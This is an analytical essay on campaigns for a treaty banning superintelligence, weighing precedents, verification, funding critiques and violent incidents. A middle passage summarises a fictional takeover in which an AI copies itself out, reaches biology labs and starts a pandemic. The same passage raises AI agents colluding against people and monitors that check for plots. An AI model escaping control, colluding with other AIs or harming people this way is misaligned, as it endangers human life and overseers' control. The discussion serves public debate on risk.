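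The Canadian lawmakers who back ControlAI's campaign ask Canada to negotiate a ban, which goes much further than the Paris Call their government signed. Canada can't impose a ban on American and Chinese companies, but it could offer to host the talks, as it did for the treaties on the ozone layer and landmines.

### Who would lead, and would China join?

A country that leads treaty talks has to be powerful enough for others to take its proposal seriously, and willing to accept limits itself. The United States is powerful enough, but its president, Donald Trump, describes AI as a race that America is winning. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, Sanders nonetheless urged Trump to work with him on a ban. Representative Ro Khanna asked only for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

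Lord Hunt and Ben Lake want Britain to take the lead. Britain has a respected AI Security Institute and will chair the G20, which includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a proposal there, and it can't make binding law. A British government that has refused to ban superintelligence at home would also have trouble asking others to ban it.

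An American president who wanted a treaty but couldn't get it through the Senate could make an executive agreement instead, but a successor could abandon it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way, and Donald Trump left it three years later. China would have good reason to hesitate before shutting down its AI industry in return for a promise that might last only until the next American election.

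Publicly, China has supported international AI rules more than the United States has. It signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. That July it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this commits China to stop developing anything, and supporting global governance is easier when the United States is sure to reject it.

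China might still gain more from a halt than the United States would, because a country that expects to lose a race gives up less by calling it off. But a halt enforced through the supply of advanced chips, which America and its allies largely control, could look to China like a continuation of existing export controls. That is presumably why MIRI's draft gives China its own inspectors and an equal vote. China's willingness to admit American inspectors would be a better sign of its intentions than another declaration.

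### Verification and countries that refuse

Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which need large plants to enrich uranium. He is probably wrong about terrorist groups at present, because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and al-Qaeda would struggle to get either unnoticed.

His argument becomes stronger with time. Suppose someone needs 100,000 chips to build a superintelligence today. If better algorithms cut that number to a third each year, the estimate MIRI's researchers use, about 400 chips would be enough in five years (100,000 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 410). Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss a site with 100,000 chips but might well miss one with 400. Verification therefore looks feasible at the start of a treaty but increasingly doubtful later, unless a ban on research into better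 algorithms, like the one in MIRI's draft, works.

Campaigners have a reasonable answer to the problem of small countries that refuse to join. A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make the advanced chips or the machines and materials needed to produce them. If those countries took part, they could cut off supplies to a country that stayed out. MIRI's draft adds sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on data centres. Campaigners also argue that refusing would bring no advantage, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten whoever built it. Lord Hunt similarly said that none of China, Britain and Trump's America had an interest in losing control of its military systems.

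A critic could accept this for North Korea but not for a great power. Bombing a data centre in Russia or China might start a nuclear war, so those governments may not believe the threat. If someone carried it out, millions could die to prevent a danger that might not have been real. The appeal to self-interest also works only on governments that already think superintelligence is uncontrollable.

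Both supporters and critics of an AI treaty can cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, yet only nine have them today. But North Korea joined the treaty, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Critics can reply that this record isn't good enough for superintelligence, because the world has survived nine nuclear powers but campaigners themselves say one uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone.

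### What public pressure did for earlier treaties

In the January debate, Hunt cited treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that governments can cooperate in dangerous times, and Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Campaigners also point to the ban on biological weapons. Citizens contributed much more to some of these agreements than to others.

Public pressure probably mattered most in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. The tests had spread radioactive fallout, and researchers in St Louis found traces of it in children's baby teeth. Women's groups marched, and thousands of scientists signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling. Kennedy then worked with campaigners to build support for the treaty before the Senate approved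 it by 80 votes to 19. But the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both superpowers the year before. The treaty banned only tests they could detect from a distance and still allowed underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how to inspect for those.

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is closer to today's AI campaigns. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, and in June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but neither country froze its arsenal. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election.

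Hunt was presumably thinking of the treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has argued that protest helped push American presidents, including Reagan, towards arms talks. Protest is a less convincing explanation of why these talks succeeded, since it had peaked years before and Gorbachev had since come to power. The movement may have got negotiations started, but it never got the freeze it asked for. The United States left the treaty in 2019, saying Russia had violated it.

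Renouncing biological weapons took much less public pressure. When Richard Nixon did so in 1969, Americans were already angry about chemical weapons. The year before, thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah. But no mass movement was campaigning specifically against biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made the case to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who had become Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson's approach was much like ControlAI's, except that he already knew the official he needed to persuade.

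He also had an easier case to make, because Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, whereas Trump expects superintelligence to decide who wins. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did include inspections, which the chemical industry helped to design. Most leading AI companies have shown no comparable interest in a treaty that would stop their main projects, though Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

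About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day in 1987, and it took until 2009 for every country to join, although Clement-Jones told the Lords that all had signed within two years. Members of the public contributed early, mostly by changing what they bought. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFC gases could destroy the ozone layer, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of CFCs in them. American manufacturers then had less to lose from a treaty, and some reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and went on to sell substitutes.

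The Montreal Protocol also dealt well with countries that refused to join. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to phase them out. An AI treaty could copy both measures by denying chips to countries that stayed out and sharing useful, specialised AI with those that joined. It would be harder to find a substitute that companies would accept, because specialised AI might satisfy a hospital but probably not investors who are paying for a machine that can do every job.

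The 1997 ban on landmines is the best example of a treaty that citizens won without the United States, Russia or China. A coalition of campaign groups built support for it, Canada invited governments to Ottawa to sign, and 122 did. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Canada or Britain could lead a similar treaty on superintelligence. It might make the technology less respectable, but it would not bind most of the companies trying to build superintelligence. Members might also leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

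## Objections to the campaigns' claims, funding and side effects

Some critics would oppose the campaigns even if every country were willing to sign a treaty and able to enforce it. They doubt the forecast behind the campaigns and the motives of some people who repeat it, and they worry about how the warnings affect people who believe them.

### A disputed forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) replies that nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals people intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

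On the first question, the book relies heavily on analogies. It argues that natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet left them craving ice cream, so training an AI to be helpful might leave it with strange desires. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas a developer can stop training, test the model and change it. Developers may also get help from AI in working out how to control its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve that problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus takes this seriously but finds it hard to rule out an AI that is useful for such research and still safe.

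Even a misaligned superintelligence might fail to take over. In the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at the company and the laboratories would make each step harder, as would cheap AI models that checked Sable's messages for signs of a plot. Billions of other AI agents might also obstruct Sable, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to side with each other rather than with people.

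The third question is how society reacts. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found that combination implausible in December 2025. A year later, outside evaluators were testing the leading companies' models and California had a law on the most advanced AI, so precautions were stronger than in the story. But Congress still hadn't passed any of the bills that would let the US government block a dangerous model.

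The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book hardly defends two further premises. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence that just answers questions well and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer agrees that a superintelligence with its own goals could kill everyone, but expects companies to end up with AI that is superhuman only in some respects.

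Even with these doubts, the estimated risk of extinction can remain substantial. If a reader gives each of Kraus's three questions an even chance of turning out badly, given that the earlier ones have, the chance of extinction is 12.5% (0.5^3). That is slightly higher than the 10% that campaigners attribute to many experts. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, which would require about a 99.8% chance of a bad outcome on each question. Kraus's objection is therefore much stronger against Yudkowsky's figure than against the case for worrying.

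Critics also complain that campaigners cite experts who agree with them and dismiss the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares quote eminent researchers who fear extinction, but compare the field to alchemy when its members say they can manage the danger. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) attributes to Stuart Russell the view that concern about advanced AI is the consensus among the field's foremost experts. That claim is fair, since most of the researchers in Field's survey thought their colleagues should be concerned, but agreement that AI is a concern isn't a consensus that it will kill everyone or that governments should halt it.

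Campaigners can partly defend themselves by pointing out that people who make a living from AI have reasons to play down its dangers, so their admissions are more informative than their reassurances. But an expert who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also puts the chance of avoiding it at 90%, and a campaigner who trusts the first number has to explain what is wrong with the second.

The best reply is that the case for a treaty doesn't require certainty. The Argument describes Yudkowsky's view that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it first and investigate afterwards. Kraus also concludes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

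This reply assumes that someone can estimate the chance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that nobody can estimate it well enough to guide policy, because there are no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They are right that 10% isn't a measurement, but a government that rejects every estimate also has no basis for assuming that the risk is negligible.

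The reply also assumes that a treaty would work and that its downsides would be small compared with the danger. Grounding a plane is certain to prevent the crash, and the passengers can take another flight, but a treaty might drive research into secret sites, and military enforcement could start a war. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could therefore support a treaty they expect to remove most of that risk with few downsides, while someone who puts it at 20% could oppose a treaty they expect to fail.

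### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

A company that warns its product might take over the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Swoboda and colleagues describe several critics who are suspicious of such warnings. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who go from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, and notes that some of them invest heavily in it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies talk about extinction to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they already cause.

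The investor Marc Andreessen made a different accusation in a 2023 essay, based on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers." Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the laws removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The theory doesn't require anyone to lie about the danger. Andreessen has his own interest as an investor in AI companies, and he helps fund an election network that wants light regulation.

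Critics direct accusations of regulatory capture mostly at Anthropic, which warns about AI more than its competitors do and asks for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to capture regulators. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic spends money to get rules it likes, including through the Public First election network. But the California law it endorsed in 2025 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep start-ups out.

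In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

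The leak is poor evidence for what Sacks and LeCun alleged, because a company that wanted to shut out rivals would probably ask for strict licensing, which this bill lacks. But it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic prefers rules that would rarely block its own activities. Replacing several state laws with one mild federal law would suit any large developer, whatever its managers believe about the risk of extinction.

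AI companies may well believe their own warnings that AI could kill everyone. *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, so he had little reason to advertise its products. The Argument's reviewer also thinks the companies mean what they say about superintelligence, and that some are trying to build it even though they think it could kill everyone, because they hope to make it safe along the way.

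Andreessen's theory fits the campaign groups less well than the companies. MIRI's draft treaty would end the training of larger models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company lobbying for its own profit would not support a law that shut down its business. But the groups depend on the companies' executives for credibility. ControlAI starts its briefings with a list of names that includes Altman and Amodei, so if they are exaggerating what their systems will be able to do, ControlAI is passing the exaggeration on to legislators.

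### A small group of donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued since 2023 that a few billionaires built the movement against extinction risk. Much of their money comes from technology, and several of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported the Tarbell Center, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI. It also paid for the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in congressional offices and government departments. In 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that some of these fellows were working on AI policy, and critics told him the arrangement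 gave a billionaire's priorities too much influence in Washington.

The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from one gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start the Institute and supports several other groups, including MIRI.

| Who paid | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency worth about $665m when he gave it in 2021 |
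| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | About $23m |
| Coefficient Giving (as Open Philanthropy) | MIRI | $7.7m in 2020 |
| Future of Life Institute | Institute for Family Studies | $550,000, recommended in 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $150,000 |
| ControlAI | YouGov | Fee for the 2025 British poll, not published |

A politician could therefore read an article by a Tarbell fellow, get advice from a Horizon fellow and see a poll commissioned by a campaign group, and mistake them for three independent signs of concern. Depending on a few donors also makes the groups fragile. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million in 2022 and went bankrupt that November. Its new managers then tried to find out where the money had gone.

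Two of the donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. Critics can argue that people with a stake in Anthropic are funding fear that benefits the company. But a treaty that halted the training of larger models would probably make that stake worth far less, so the investments are a more plausible motive for supporting mild regulation than for supporting MIRI.

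Campaigners reply that someone has to pay for advocacy and that the industry pays much more, including $75 million from Andreessen, his business partner and the Brockmans for a single election network. They can also say that donors don't control what everyone concludes. Kraus wrote that the book's thesis was unproven while he was a Tarbell fellow, and he had previously worked at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Pollsters with no policy to promote also find that most Americans want more regulation, so that majority isn't a product of donor-funded polls.

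This defends the results well, but the choice of subject less well. Funders can influence a debate by choosing which questions pollsters ask, even if the results are accurate. The simplest remedy is to disclose the funder. ControlAI's sponsorship of the YouGov poll is public, but Engagious and Seismic published their message tests without naming a funder.

### Despair and missed dates

In April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because survival was unattainable. Someone who believed that might reasonably give up on politics or on planning a life. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 56% agreed that humanity was doomed because of climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives.

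Researchers have not measured despair about AI in a comparable way. Forbes reported in 2025 that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared she might not live to graduate, but she didn't give up on the problem and went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Readers of Johanna's frightening article didn't give up on the subject either, but she questioned them immediately, so her experiment can't show what years of such articles would do. Yudkowsky and Soares now end their book with things readers can do, which suggests they want to avoid the effect of the 2022 announcement.

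Campaigners can also lose credibility when their predictions fail. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. That didn't happen, and opponents of environmental regulation have quoted him ever since. Coxon has warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and critics can cite that warning if it doesn't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about dates and say they don't know when superintelligence will arrive.

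Even an accurate forecast can look wrong afterwards. If the chance of extinction by 2030 is 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will be alive in 2031 to ridicule the warning. A successful treaty would also make the warning look wrong, because nobody would see the disaster it prevented. Programmers fixed many computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Campaigners can limit the damage to their credibility by giving probabilities and saying in advance what would change their minds. PauseAI advises leaving out caveats until someone asks, which makes this harder.

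### Attacks and threats

Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he then struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. Nobody was hurt.

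The Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home is the clearest case of an attack linked to fear of extinction. Investigators found online writings in which Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack, warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026, *Beyond Misuse*). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). Someone fired a gun at Altman's home two days later, but *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the authorities had attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI.

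Most other attackers seem to have had different motives. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) lists sabotage and arson in several European countries, much of it by anarchists who objected to surveillance, war or damage to nature. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre.

| Date | Incident | Apparent motive | Link to fear of extinction |
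|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at a data centre site in Meudon, France | Surveillance and the war in Gaza | None stated |
| November 2025 | Alleged threat to OpenAI's staff from someone associated with Stop AI | Stopping advanced AI | Likely |
| January 2026 | Attack on power cables in Berlin | Fossil fuels and data centres' use of electricity | None stated |
| 6 April 2026 | Shots at a councillor's home in Indianapolis | A local data centre | None stated |
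| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home | Writings about extinction | Strong |
| September 2026 | Vandalism at an AI laboratory | Graffiti against data centres | Unclear |

Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, connects the September vandalism with growing anxiety about an AI doomsday, but the slogan "Burn the Data Centers" would also fit several other complaints. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, describes the Zizians, a small group with alleged links to several killings, as united by the aim of thwarting AI. But neither of the two people whose deaths in January 2025 drew attention to the group worked on AI. One was a landlord in California and the other was a border agent in Vermont.

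Threats have increased as well. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of violence related to AI. By July, the Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a surge of violent rhetoric and threats. San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The motives varied here too, and one man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff was complaining about a theft.

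Some people in Silicon Valley blamed critics of AI for the attack on Altman's home. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some critiques were "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". His colleague Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favourably after reading them in full.

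Lehane's complaint has a serious argument behind it. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could see attacking them as self-defence. Campaigners can answer that, by their own reasoning, an attack would be useless because other companies would carry on and only a worldwide halt would help. That should convince anyone who follows the argument through, but it may not convince someone in a mental health crisis.

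The campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI disclosed that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years, and said he had never held a role or attended an event. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one of the messages, from December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A PauseAI moderator threatened to ban him if he advocated violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would.

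Five months earlier, a co-founder of Stop AI allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat but had alerted the security staff of the major AI companies. PauseAI's American branch pointed out that it was a separate organisation whose volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

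PauseAI argues that without peaceful groups, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Moreno-Gama's case can support either side. He found two such groups and allegedly attacked anyway, but both told him that violence was unacceptable. Nobody can count the people whom a protest or petition kept from doing something worse. Veilleux-Lepage's reading of history supports PauseAI's argument. He thinks people have tended to turn violent when they saw a real harm and no legitimate way to stop it, and he expects treating opposition to AI as a security threat to make matters worse. But his article proposes a theory without testing it.

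Campaigners also aren't the only source of alarm. Altman and Amodei have given the United Nations similar warnings. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) believe that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Campaigners can't be responsible for everyone who hears them, but they can control how certain they sound and whether they describe executives as opponents to regulate or as murderers.

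### What a ban would cost

In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson calls Yudkowsky and Soares's plan extreme and says it would effectively outlaw promising progress. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt a technology and redesign their work around it. That would give people time to notice and fix problems.

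They favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. Governments would require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen defences at the points an attacker must pass through. A terrorist who gets a virus design from an AI, for example, still has to obtain the DNA, so companies that make DNA can screen their orders. Such measures help whether the danger comes from AI or from a human expert.

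Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting who may build AI would make society more fragile. Knowledge of how to build it is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If only a few organisations could build advanced AI, people would all depend on the same few systems, and one flaw could affect everyone.

Campaigners answer that resilience works only for disasters that leave someone to recover. A bank can learn from a cyberattack, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would be left to learn from the first superintelligence that got out of control. They say that an AI weak enough to test safely is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so surviving earlier failures proves little. Kraus asks why they expect such a sharp difference. If abilities grow gradually, engineers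 could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

Slow adoption also offers limited reassurance, because it protects people only from an AI that has to spread through hospitals and factories before it can do much damage. Campaigners are more afraid of a system that escapes from the company building it before any customer has adopted it. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides accepted that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and they mainly disagree about whether it will.

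A halt could lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the danger seriously, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal illness. He reasons that everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance, so for them even a large risk might be worth taking.

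Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on how much it lowers the risk of extinction and how many deaths superintelligence would have prevented in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ten-year halt would lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would save 415 million lives on average. About 600 million people will die of all causes over those ten years, so the halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if superintelligence would have prevented more than about 70% of those deaths. If the halt lowered the risk by only one percentage point, that threshold would fall to about 14%. Counting people who haven't been born yet would favour the halt much more, because extinction would deprive all of them of a life.

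Campaigners also dispute how much the world would give up under a halt. MIRI's draft would still allow existing models and specialised AI, and if these could deliver most of the cures, a halt would delay fewer of them. Nobody knows what share of AI's benefits requires a system that is better than people at everything.

The fear that a ban would concentrate power is harder to dismiss, since MIRI's own researchers acknowledge that their agreement would create openings for authoritarian abuse. Campaigners reply that the present race concentrates power too. A firm that managed to control a superintelligence would be more powerful than any inspector. The Argument's reviewer suggests telling voters that no company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs.

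At first the inspectors would have no reason to visit ordinary homes. But as algorithms improved, states would have to watch the owners of ever smaller clusters of chips. The draft's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to prevent that, but governments would have to monitor what scientists study and publish to enforce it.
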